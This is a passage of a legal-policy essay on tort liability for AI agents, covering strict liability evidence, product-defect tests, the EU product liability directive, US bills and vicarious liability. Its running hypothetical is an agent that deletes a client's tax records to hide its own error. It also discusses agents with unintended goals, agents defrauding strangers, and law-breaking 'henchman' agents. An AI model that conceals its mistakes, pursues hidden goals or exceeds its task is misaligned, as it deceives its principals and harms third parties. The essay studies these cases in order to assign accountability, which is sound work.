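Shavell's model predicts that companies respond to the damages they expect to pay. Some of the better evidence for this comes from workers' compensation. In the early twentieth century, American states began requiring employers to compensate injured workers regardless of fault, and workers gave up most of their rights to sue. Large employers pay higher insurance premiums if their own workers make more claims. Benefits differ between states, and in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi used these differences and data on deaths at work to estimate the effect on safety. They concluded that without workers' compensation, the rate of fatal accidents at work would be about a third higher.

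This supports Weil's combination of strict liability and insurance, at least for frequent accidents. An insurer can learn from a factory's record because factories have many injuries. It could learn in the same way from the files that agents wrongly delete or the purchases they make without permission. A catastrophe that has never happened has no claims record, so insurers would have to rely on tests of the model.

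The evidence from chemical spills is less encouraging and harder to interpret. Polluters were strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites in 27 American states in 1987 and in 40 by 1995, while the other states relied on negligence. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) compared the number of spills reported to the EPA in each state and year. After adjusting for the amount of industry and the number of small plants, it found that states with strict liability generally had 30 to 70% more spills.

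One possible reason is that small firms were judgment-proof. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, small plants accounted for a disproportionate share of the spills in strict liability states. Alberini and Austin also estimated the two groups of states separately and predicted about the same number of acid spills for an average state under either rule, 9.5 with strict liability and 10.9 with negligence. The strict liability states had more spills mainly because they had more plants, particularly small ones. They may also have been better at reporting spills. For chlorinated solvents, the difference disappeared once the calculation adjusted for each state's mix of industries.

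States may also have adopted strict liability because they already had serious spills. In their 1999 follow-up, Alberini and Austin estimated each state's likelihood of adopting the rule together with the rule's effect. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt it, and after allowing for this, strict liability reduced the severity of spills. Austin and Alberini (2001), in a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, report that spills also became less frequent. The estimated effect of strict liability reversed when the statistical method changed, so it deserves some caution. The finding about small firms is more consistent, since the 2001 version also suggests that they may have specialised in riskier processes, although their number didn't necessarily grow.

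The leading AI developers are far larger than Life Sciences Products, but many of the firms that adapt and deploy their models are small. A legislator who made only deployers strictly liable might therefore see the same pattern as with acid spills. Later comparisons of AI incidents between states will also have the same statistical problems, because the states with the most incidents will probably be the first to change their laws, and victims who can claim without proving fault have more reason to report a loss.

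Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of states choosing their own rules. Angelova, Armantier, Attanasi and Hiriart (2014), in *Relative performance of liability rules*, had participants play companies that could pay to make an accident less likely. Strict liability and negligence increased spending on safety by about the same amount. But participants spent much more on safety than the theory predicted even when they weren't liable, so liability made less difference than expected. Being unable to pay for the full damage didn't reduce their spending, although the theory didn't predict that it would with the amounts used. People playing for small sums may care more about harming others than a company under pressure from competitors does. The experiment supports the idea that the two rules produce similar care, but it doesn't show how a developer would weigh safety against being first to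 release a new model.

Helland and Tabarrok studied the people who receive damages, whereas the evidence above is about those who pay them. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once they were 18 years old. The manufacturer had designed the plane long before then, so any sudden change in safety at that age had to come from owners and pilots. In a sample of 20,000 aircraft from records covering 1982 to 2003, the probability of an accident fell by about 11% when owners lost the right to sue the manufacturer. The figure was almost the same for only those planes that turned 18 after the law changed. Helland and Tabarrok found no such effect when they repeated the test as if the law had passed in 1987, which suggests that age alone was not the cause. Tabarrok later gave the published version's estimate as 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal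 Revolution, 2013).

Owners also cut night flying, which is more dangerous, by about two-thirds, though from a low level. The likely explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. The study doesn't show that manufacturers' liability made flying more dangerous overall, because it leaves out anything manufacturers did to make their designs safer while they could still be sued.

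In Shavell's model, when both sides can reduce the risk, a court can restore the victim's reason to take care by refusing or reducing damages if the victim was careless. But this doesn't restore the victim's reason to do less of the risky activity, because a firm that gives an agent more and more of its work, for example, isn't necessarily careless. Shavell proves that no rule based only on the two sides' care and the harm can give both of them the right incentive to limit their activity, because that would require each of them to bear the whole loss.

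For AI, the choice should therefore depend partly on what the victim could have done to prevent the loss. The accounting firm decides which folders its agent can delete and whether to keep a second backup. It would have less reason to make those decisions carefully if the developer had to pay for every loss. Its claim is therefore better suited to negligence, or to strict liability with a deduction for the firm's own carelessness. The firm's client had no control over the agent or the server, and a company that someone else's agent breaks into had no say in whether anyone ran that agent. Strict liability would do little to make these victims careless, and they wouldn't have to prove what the developer should have done.

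## Judging the system as a product: tests for a defect

Strict liability for dangerous activities applies to whoever carries them out. Product liability is a separate kind of strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for an injury only if a defect in its product caused it. The court examines the product rather than anyone's state of mind, which makes product liability the closest legal parallel to impact alignment.

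A product can injure people without being defective, as a sharp kitchen knife can. Judges have spent decades arguing about how to tell whether a product is defective, and anyone who wants to judge an AI agent by its results has the same problem.

### Why manufacturers pay without proof of fault

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when the fourth exploded in her hand and cut it badly. She could not point to anything the bottling company had done wrong. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the majority of the Supreme Court of California upheld her award anyway, because the jury could infer negligence from the explosion. The glassmaker had almost infallible tests for hidden flaws, but the bottling company refilled used bottles without repeating those tests.

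Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win, but he thought the court should openly adopt strict liability instead of relying on negligence. If a jury could find carelessness even when the company had good evidence of care, he argued, the company was in effect already liable without fault. He gave other reasons too. A manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring, but the public can't. An injury may ruin the person who suffers it, whereas the manufacturer can insure against such losses and spread the cost among its customers. Someone who doesn't know how the factory works can't identify the cause of a flaw or refute the company's evidence. Customers have also stopped inspecting what they buy, because they lack the skill and have come to trust brands through advertising.

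Traynor wrote only for himself in 1944, but the whole Supreme Court of California agreed with him in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a power tool that worked as a saw, drill and lathe. He was using it as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts testified that the screws were inadequate and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. Traynor wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells an article knowing that buyers won't inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. It didn't matter whether Greenman had relied on the company's brochure, because by selling the machine the company had implied that it would do its job safely.

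Most of Traynor's reasons apply to AI agents. An accounting firm can't inspect a model for hidden aims, and the developer can learn from the mistakes of thousands of copies. But the developer's advantage is smaller than the bottling company's, because nobody has an almost infallible test for an agent that hides its errors. Traynor also restricted liability to injuries traceable to the product as it reached the market. That limit is hard to apply to an agent whose developer changes it every month.

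### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American lawyers distinguish three kinds of product defect, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sets a separate standard for each in its 1998 volume on products. The Supreme Court of California's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) contains examples of all three. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a flaw in one soda bottle out of ten thousand. A design defect, such as the lack of rear-view mirrors on an earthmoving machine, is a fault in the plan, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a lack of adequate warnings or instructions, such as those for fitting a telescope's sun filter.

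Manufacturing defects are the easiest to prove, because the court only has to compare the product with its intended design or with other units. If the accounting firm's copy of the agent lost a safety setting during installation and every other copy kept it, that copy would have a manufacturing defect.

An agent that hides its errors because of how the developer trained it is harder to classify. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California described a manufacturing defect as a difference from the manufacturer's intended result or from supposedly identical units. The agent differs from what its developer intended but is the same as every other copy. Under the first test, misalignment is a manufacturing defect, which the client could prove by comparing the agent's conduct with the developer's published rules for its behaviour. Under the second, it is a design defect, which is much harder to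 prove. Courts would probably call it a design defect, since the agent is what the developer's chosen training methods produce. The client could still reasonably argue for a manufacturing defect, because the training failed to produce the behaviour the developer specified, much as a faulty mould fails to produce the bottle in the drawing.

The agent would have a warning defect if the developer knew that it sometimes trusted corrupted backups and didn't tell the firm. A warning might have persuaded the firm to keep a second backup, but it would not have directly helped the firm's client, who never sees the agent's instructions.

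### The two tests for a defective design

Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, on a sloping building site. When his load of lumber seemed to tip, other workers shouted at him to jump. He did, and a piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader should have had outriggers (arms that steady the machine), a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts said seat belts would have made it harder to escape, and that the ground was too steep for such a machine. The jury found for the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told jurors to decide whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The court then set out two ways to prove a design defect.

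Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, also called risk-utility, the claimant must show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Jurors can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. A product can pass one test and fail the other, and Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a model jury instruction with notes, explains that passing one is not a defence to a claim under the other.

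The Supreme Court of California later restricted the consumer-expectation test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule's ankles broke in a collision, and she claimed that a wheel of her Camaro had come loose and crushed the floor against her feet. The court held that ordinary drivers do not know how a car's frame should withstand a particular collision, so the jury should have weighed only risks and benefits. It let her award of $1.65 million stand because the mistake had probably made no difference. The consumer-expectation test is for failures that people can judge from everyday experience, such as a bus with no handrail within reach of a seat.

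Neither test depends on what an AI agent was trying to do, but the agent's motive can affect which test a claimant can use. People who buy office software expect it not to destroy their files to hide its own mistakes. A jury wouldn't need an expert to find that an agent that did this was less safe than its users expected. But few people have an everyday expectation about how many copied files an agent should open before relying on a backup. If the agent opened a few intact files and a hardware fault had ruined the rest, the jury would have to weigh risks and benefits.

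Suppose, with invented figures, that customers run the agent on a million clean-up jobs a year and that one job in 10,000 destroys files nobody can replace, at an average loss of $50,000. The total loss is

100 × $50,000 = $5 million a year.

The client's lawyers propose two changes to the design.

| Alternative design | Extra cost per job | Extra cost per year | Losses prevented | Saving per year |
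|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an employee before any permanent deletion | $1 | $1 million | 80 of 100 | $4 million |
| Open and test every file in the backup | $10 | $10 million | 90 of 100 | $4.5 million |

An agent that deletes files without asking has a defective design, because asking would cost $1 million and prevent $4 million of losses. Failing to test every file is not a defect, because the tests would cost more than twice what they save. In the hardware fault case, an employee who read the backup log would have approved the deletion, so asking would not have saved the records. Only testing every file could have saved them, so no defect caused the client's loss.

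The lawyers might suggest that the agent wait a month before permanently deleting anything. This would prevent nearly all the losses, but it would also delay freeing any disk space by a month, and a jury can count that against the proposal.

The figures only illustrate the test. American courts usually reject product liability claims for purely financial losses, so the client might have to sue for negligence or breach of contract even if the design was defective.

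### How strict liability for design came to resemble negligence

Weighing the cost of a safer design against the harm it would prevent is very close to Judge Hand's test for negligence. An association of trial lawyers objected in *Barker* that any such balancing "rings of negligence". The Supreme Court of California replied that judges often can't avoid it. Moving a car's fuel tank might prevent one explosion but make the car more dangerous in commoner accidents. (Similarly, an agent that asks about every deletion may teach employees to approve everything without reading it.)

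The court also thought the test still differed from negligence in two ways. The manufacturer has to justify the design, whereas in a negligence case the claimant has to prove carelessness. The jury also judges the design with hindsight, so a manufacturer can lose even if it took every reasonable precaution. Suppose a developer trains an agent by the best method known in 2026, and in 2027 researchers discover that this method teaches agents to hide errors, which an inexpensive change would prevent. The developer was not negligent in 2026, but a jury using hindsight could still find the design defective.

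The Restatement's 1998 volume largely removes both differences. It counts a design as defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and the claimant usually has to show that one existed. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted this rule, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American courts. *Constructing a Roof Before the Foundation Is Prepared*, an article in the same law journal, attacks it as "a wish list from manufacturing America" that makes the law "more restrictive than negligence".

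Henderson and Twerski are right that a design can be bad only in comparison with something, and even the consumer-expectation test compares the product with an expectation. But requiring the claimant to supply the alternative design works better for loaders than for AI. An engineer can draw a loader with outriggers. An outsider can easily propose that an AI agent ask before it deletes, but can hardly retrain a frontier model to show that a different method would have stopped it from hiding errors. The rule would therefore favour claims about missing restrictions over claims about what an agent is trying to do, although hidden aims may be the more dangerous defect. The burden of proof in *Barker* suits AI better, because the developer has the test results and can afford the experiments.

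Anyone who adopts impact alignment as a standard outside court needs a comparison too. An agent that destroys files in 100 of a million jobs may be far better or far worse than the clerks who used to do the work, and we can't tell which from the number of losses alone. If the standard is a careful clerk, an agent that loses fewer files than the clerk passes, even if asking the user a quick question would prevent most of its remaining losses. If the standard is the best agent on the market, every other agent fails. It would be more useful to ask whether a practical change to the agent would have prevented the harm, because the developer would also learn what to fix. Some harm will remain that no practical change would have prevented, and an evaluator shouldn't count it as evidence of a bad design.

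### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive and explicitly covers AI. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it doesn't treat information, such as the text of an e-book, as a product.

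Under European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large may expect, not what a particular buyer did expect. A warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. The sale of a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective, so courts can't simply compare every agent with the best one available.

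The directive also covers products that change after sale. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

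The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But someone with a plausible case can make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and the court must presume a defect if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.

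A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to qualify. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The rules ease the same problem of proof as *Barker* but don't go as far, since *Barker* requires the manufacturer to justify its design once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury.

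A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't plead ignorance of published research. The relevant period includes the time when the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that was still updating its agent in 2027 probably couldn't defend itself by proving that the defect was undiscoverable in 2026. The European Union lets member states keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it.

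This defence is hard to reconcile with the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour. If the defect is the agent's particular habit of hiding errors, perhaps nobody could have discovered it. But if the defect is the agent's general tendency to develop unpredicted habits, every developer already knows about it, and the defence would almost never succeed. Courts will have to choose between these readings, and their choice will largely determine how strict the directive is for AI.

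Only natural persons can receive compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically certified psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data, but not data used for professional purposes, even in part. The accounting firm therefore has no claim. Its client probably has none either, even if they are a private individual, because the firm used the records in its work. If the same agent deleted a family's photographs from a home computer, the family could claim, unless it could restore them free from a backup. The payment can be reduced if the injured person was careless, but not because a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness, contributed to the damage.

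The directive originally applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continued for products marketed before that date, so neither covered products marketed on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the new directive's date to 8 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country missed the deadline, claimants would have to use its older law, because a private claimant generally can't enforce a directive against a company. Judges would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed.

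In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. Both companies and individuals could have used it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. A business such as the accounting firm therefore still depends on its contract and on national negligence law, and doesn't get the help with evidence that the product liability directive gives private individuals.

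### Court rulings and bills in the United States

American courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the developer of a companion chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was a service. The judge treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed, a division similar to the European one between software and information. According to the National Law Review, the ruling came at an early stage and the case ended after a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Similar claims against OpenAI are pending in San Francisco.

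US Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act on 30 September 2025 to settle the question by statute. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) describes the act as classifying AI systems as products, so that people can bring product liability claims when one causes harm. Hawley compared such a system to a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child. A year later, at the Senate hearing that Krishnan covered, he was still arguing that companies should pay when they make "a faulty product". The senators at that hearing reached no agreement on what to do next. Both of Hawley's remarks imply a test for defects, because a toymaker isn't liable when a child is hurt by tripping over a toy car that has no defect.

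On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, put forward the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as draft legislation to clarify when developers are liable for harm by their agents and to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It would most help people like the accounting firm's client, who never dealt with the developer.

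New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 comes closest to judging AI by outcome alone. It would classify chatbots as products and give their providers a duty to ensure that using them "does not cause injury to a user". A provider would be liable for any such injury even if it had taken all reasonable care. Legislators introduced the bill on 5 October 2026. An Assembly committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, but neither house has passed it.

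Current New Jersey law imposes strict liability, but the claimant has to prove a manufacturing, design or warning defect. A manufacturer can answer a design claim by showing that no practical alternative existed. The National Law Review notes that the bill leaves it unclear whether either rule would still apply. Courts might read a defect requirement into the bill because it calls the chatbot a product. If they didn't, a user who asked a chatbot for a sensible running plan, followed it and sprained an ankle could claim against the provider. No better design would have prevented the injury, so the provider could protect itself only by refusing questions about exercise. The provider might not be the developer, because the bill also covers businesses that only make a chatbot available on their websites.

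The New Jersey bill's liability rule protects only users. It would not help the accounting firm's client, even though the client had less control over the agent than any user did. Legislators could extend the rule to bystanders and still not accept reasonable care as an excuse. They could also require that the system be defective and make the provider justify its design.

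## Combining the standards: fault in the agent, payment by the principal

A law can judge an agent's conduct and make someone else pay for it, even if they were not at fault. When a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the court examines how the driver behaved, but vicarious liability makes the employer pay even if it chose, trained and supervised him well. Under a similar rule for AI, courts would judge the agent by its intent or its care, and the developer or deployer would pay whenever the agent failed that test.

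### How an employer comes to pay

The claimant must first show that the employee did something wrong. If the driver hit the cyclist because of a sudden heart attack that nobody could have foreseen, he wasn't negligent, and his employer owes nothing.

The wrong must also fall within the scope of the job. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* gives the example of a man hired to move furniture who stops on the way for packing tape and a lottery ticket and hits someone's car. The employer still pays if the departure from the job is small, which courts call a detour, but not if it is larger, which they call a frolic. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats conduct as outside the job if it is independent of the work and the employee doesn't intend it to serve any purpose of the employer.

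An employer can't escape liability just by forbidding the conduct. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains that a prohibited act can still be an improper way of doing the job.

Once the claimant has proved both points, the employer's own care is no defence. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes this from a claim for negligent hiring or supervision, which alleges that the employer was itself at fault. An employer that must pay for its drivers' mistakes has a reason to hire better drivers and send out fewer vans. Victims also benefit, since few drivers could pay for a serious injury, and an AI agent has no money.

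In the deleted tax records case, a vicarious rule would leave the client with the loss only in the version with the undetectable hardware fault, where a clerk would have done nothing wrong. Strict liability for dangerous activities would not make that exception.

It is less clear who the employer is. The accounting firm gives the agent its tasks, but the developer trained the agent and may run it on its own servers. Huberman would make the deployer pay. The closest human comparison may be a cleaner whose company sends her to the firm's office. The cleaning company is normally liable for her carelessness, so by this comparison the developer would pay, at least while it still controls the agent.

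### Legal duties without legal personhood

American courts can't yet apply this rule to AI. As Weil notes, an AI system has no duties under tort law, so it can't commit a tort for a company to be liable for.

One solution is to give AI agents legal duties. In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose treating them as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. They argue that agents able to read a law and reason about it should have to obey it, and that developers should have to design them to do so. The duties would cover the central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law rather than every regulation. Like people, agents would sometimes be allowed to take actions that might turn out to be illegal.

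O'Keefe and colleagues contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever doing so benefits those principals. If the accounting firm's owner tells the agent to destroy records before an audit, a henchman destroys them as long as the firm is unlikely to be caught. A law-following agent refuses to do what its principal wants, so the proposal departs from intent alignment in the cases where intent alignment is most troubling.

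It also addresses a weakness of vicarious liability. A henchman whose principal must pay for its torts has reason to avoid mainly those that are easy to detect and trace. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the speed limit. They see their proposal as a complement to making principals pay, especially in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. There, they would require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it.

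Imposing duties on the agent doesn't compensate anyone by itself, though. If the agent breaks its duty and destroys the records, the client still needs a rule that makes someone with assets pay the debt.

### The Rhode Island and New York bills

Two state bills make that transfer without giving AI systems any duties. Both make the developer liable, however careful it was, when its system does something that would have been a wrong if a human had done it.

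The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) covers injuries from conduct that would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had engaged in it. The developer isn't liable under the bill if the user, or an intermediary that modified the system, intended the conduct or caused it by negligence. The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) has a similar structure but a narrower scope. Both exclude defamation.

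| | Rhode Island | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million |
| Who can claim | Anyone injured | Only people who were not using the model |
| No liability under the bill if a user or intermediary | Intended the conduct or caused it by negligence | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it |
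| Effect of the developer's defences | Defeat all liability, including for negligence | Defeat only strict liability |

Some wrongs, such as fraud, require a particular state of mind. If a person acting as the AI system did would have had that state of mind, both bills create a presumption that the system had it too. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence, but not by arguing that machines have no mental states. This is a practical way to handle doubts about whether a machine's intent can be proved, because the developer has the logs and can rerun the job.

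Neither bill is law. A Rhode Island committee recommended holding H 8052 for further study on 26 March 2026 (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026), and *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists it among the bills that failed that session. The New York bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026 (BillTrack50, *NY A08833*, 2025).

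The bills give a developer two defences. It can prove that the system met the standard of care for humans who do the same work. Or it can prove a "capabilities failure", meaning that the system performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be a tort or crime if a human did it. One example is an agent that tries to free disk space and can't.

In Rhode Island these defences are "absolute" and also defeat claims under existing law, which could leave some victims worse off than they are now. At present, the client could sue the developer for negligence if the developer knew from its tests that the agent sometimes trusted corrupted backups but did not warn the client. Under H 8052 that claim would fail if the agent had checked the backup as carefully as a good clerk would. New York's version avoids this problem, as did the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), an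 earlier attempt at the same law.

New York's wording has a different flaw. It frees the developer from strict liability when the user could reasonably have anticipated the conduct, even if the user wasn't careless. As users learn more about what agents do, they can anticipate more of it, so developers would become liable for less. Rhode Island's test, which depends on whether the user was negligent, is better.

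Industry groups oppose the Rhode Island bill for other reasons. Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argues that a model's original developer can see and control little of how others use it. That is true of a model people have downloaded, but much less true of one the developer runs itself. Gilrein (2026) objects that no human standard of care has been established for a general-purpose model across all its possible uses. A court wouldn't need one, because it would only have to decide how a careful clerk clears a file server, which is easier than deciding how a careful company trains a frontier model.

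### Agents with goals of their own

Vicarious liability has a serious gap when the agent is misaligned. Weil gives the example of a nightclub bouncer. The club pays if he breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Similarly, Weil thinks a company would probably not be vicariously liable for an AI system that misbehaved in pursuit of a goal that it acquired in training and its developer never intended, because the system would not have been doing its job.

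In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes a user who sends an agent online to buy party supplies. The agent starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds him. Treating the fraud as part of the shopping would badly strain existing doctrine.

The rule would therefore make someone pay when an agent is careless at its task, but might excuse everyone when the agent is malicious. The agent that hid its bookkeeping error is a borderline case, since it also freed the disk space as asked. If it had then broken into the client's own computers to destroy another copy of the records, that would have been much harder to call part of the job. The defence would get stronger the more clearly an agent was working against its principal, so a developer accused of releasing a dangerous agent would have a reason to prove that the agent had a hidden aim.

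Whether a developer must pay for damage its agent does to conceal errors affects its spending on safety. Suppose an agent wrongly destroys files 100 times a year, causing $50,000 of damage each time. In 90 cases it is careless, and in 10 it is hiding an error. The developer could eliminate the concealment for $300,000. If concealment falls outside the agent's job, the developer pays only for the 90 careless deletions and saves nothing by preventing the other 10. If concealment counts as part of the job, the fix saves the developer $500,000 in damages.

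The test also makes large sums depend on subtle questions about the agents' motives. In July 2026, Weil thought the agents at Hugging Face had stayed within their job because they were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had set as their goal. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the agents had joined in partly to help their peers, as METR found, and that this was not part of their job.

The reason for excusing employers applies only weakly to developers. The bouncer's jealousy comes from his private life, which the club neither created nor controls, but an agent has no private life. *How to Count AIs* (2026) traces an agent's goals to its training data, training rewards, instructions and surroundings, and concludes that no human will share those goals precisely. The developer chose most of those influences, so an unintended goal is more like a fault in the training than like an employee's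 private quarrel, even if the developer couldn't have predicted it.

### Ways to close the gap

Huberman solves this by defining the job by its risks. He relies on two cases in which employers paid for conduct they hadn't wanted. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship at night turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, which flooded the dock and made the ship fall against it. The American government had to pay, because damage by sailors crossing the dock was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship and its crew there. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held a children's care home liable for an employee's sexual abuse of the children, because his duties had given him a special opportunity for it.

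On this approach, a deployer pays for harm that is a characteristic risk of the agent's task. The deployer would pay for the concealment, since anyone who lets an agent keep accounts and delete files creates the risk that it will delete evidence of its mistakes. But Huberman accepts that a self-driving car's deployer might not pay for accidents outside the usual scope of driving, and the fraud on the stranger looks similar. He also describes misalignment itself as a characteristic risk of deployment. If courts took that literally, almost everything an agent did would count as part of its task, and the condition would have no effect.

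The Rhode Island and New York bills leave the condition out, so a developer can't escape liability because the agent was pursuing its own goals. They also cover a developer that has published its model for anyone to download, whereas Ramakrishnan thinks such a model no longer acts on the developer's behalf. The drawback is that the developer is liable for uses it never knew about, unless the user or an intermediary was at fault.

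*Acting with AI* (2026) divides responsibility between the user and the developer. It treats an agent that drifts from the plan it shares with its user like an employee on a frolic, so the user's vicarious liability ends and the developer faces strict product liability. This is fair to a user who could not have known about the hidden goal. But the client would have to prove a defect, and might recover nothing for a purely financial loss. The client might also have to find out why the agent acted as it did before knowing whom to sue. A legislator could make both the firm and the developer liable to the client and let them dispute the agent's motive between themselves, though a small firm might then have to pay first for a flaw in the developer's training.

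Ramakrishnan prefers to keep the negligence standard and make it easier to prove. If a model behaves much as a human would in committing an intentional tort or a crime, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He would also let victims recover for financial and emotional harm in such cases, which would help the client. This has the advantage of making flagrant misconduct the easiest kind to sue over, whatever the agent's task. But a developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care, leaving some victims of malicious agents uncompensated.

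Contracts are the least promising solution. Hyperdimensional suggests that the scope of an agent's job might include the user agreement, the user's prompt and the developer's own instructions to the model. But the developer writes both the agreement and the instructions, so it could use them to declare all misconduct outside the job, which courts don't let employers do with a staff handbook.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

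*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) warns that organisations could profit from an agent's independence and then cite that independence to avoid paying for harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with part of this problem by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously.

The law removes an excuse without creating a new ground for suing, so the client would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other basis for liability. Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that someone else was at fault. In a negligence case, arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent did may work just as well for a developer as arguing that the agent did it by itself.

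AB 316 would be more powerful if California also adopted vicarious liability for AI. A developer would then want to argue that its agent had left its job to pursue a private goal, and a judge could treat this as a form of the autonomy defence that AB 316 bars. The developer would reply that it isn't raising a defence, because the claimant must prove that the agent stayed within its job. The legislature could settle the point in advance by stating that a goal acquired in training never takes an agent outside its job.

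### Letting intent set the size of the response

A harmful outcome can be enough to start a case, and intent can then determine how severe the response should be. American federal courts already fine companies this way. Under the advisory US Sentencing Guidelines, the starting figure for a company's fine is often the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, or its gain from the offence. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which begins at 5, and multiplies the starting figure by a range that depends on the score.

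Suppose a court convicts a developer with 2,000 employees, and the starting figure is $1 million.

| Circumstances | Score | Range for the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing adds to or reduces the score | 5 | $1 million to $2 million |
| Senior managers condoned the offence | 9 | $1.8 million to $3.6 million |
| The company promptly reported it, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | 0 | $50,000 to $200,000 |

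The harm is the same in each row. The large reduction for reporting is valuable for AI because it could counter a problem Ramakrishnan fears, that liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody else is in a position to discover.

Punitive damages work similarly in civil cases. A careless employee can make an employer liable for compensation, but many American states award punitive damages against the employer only if its own conduct was worse than careless. In California, the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that a company's officer, director or managing agent authorised or ratified the conduct, personally acted with malice, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. Other states allow punitive damages against the employer for any employee's malice on the job.

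California's approach suits AI better. If the agent destroyed the records to hide its error and nobody at the developer had any warning, the developer should compensate the client, but punishing it would condemn people for an aim none of them had. If an executive had seen the agent hide errors in tests and released it anyway, the executive's recklessness would justify punishing the developer as well.

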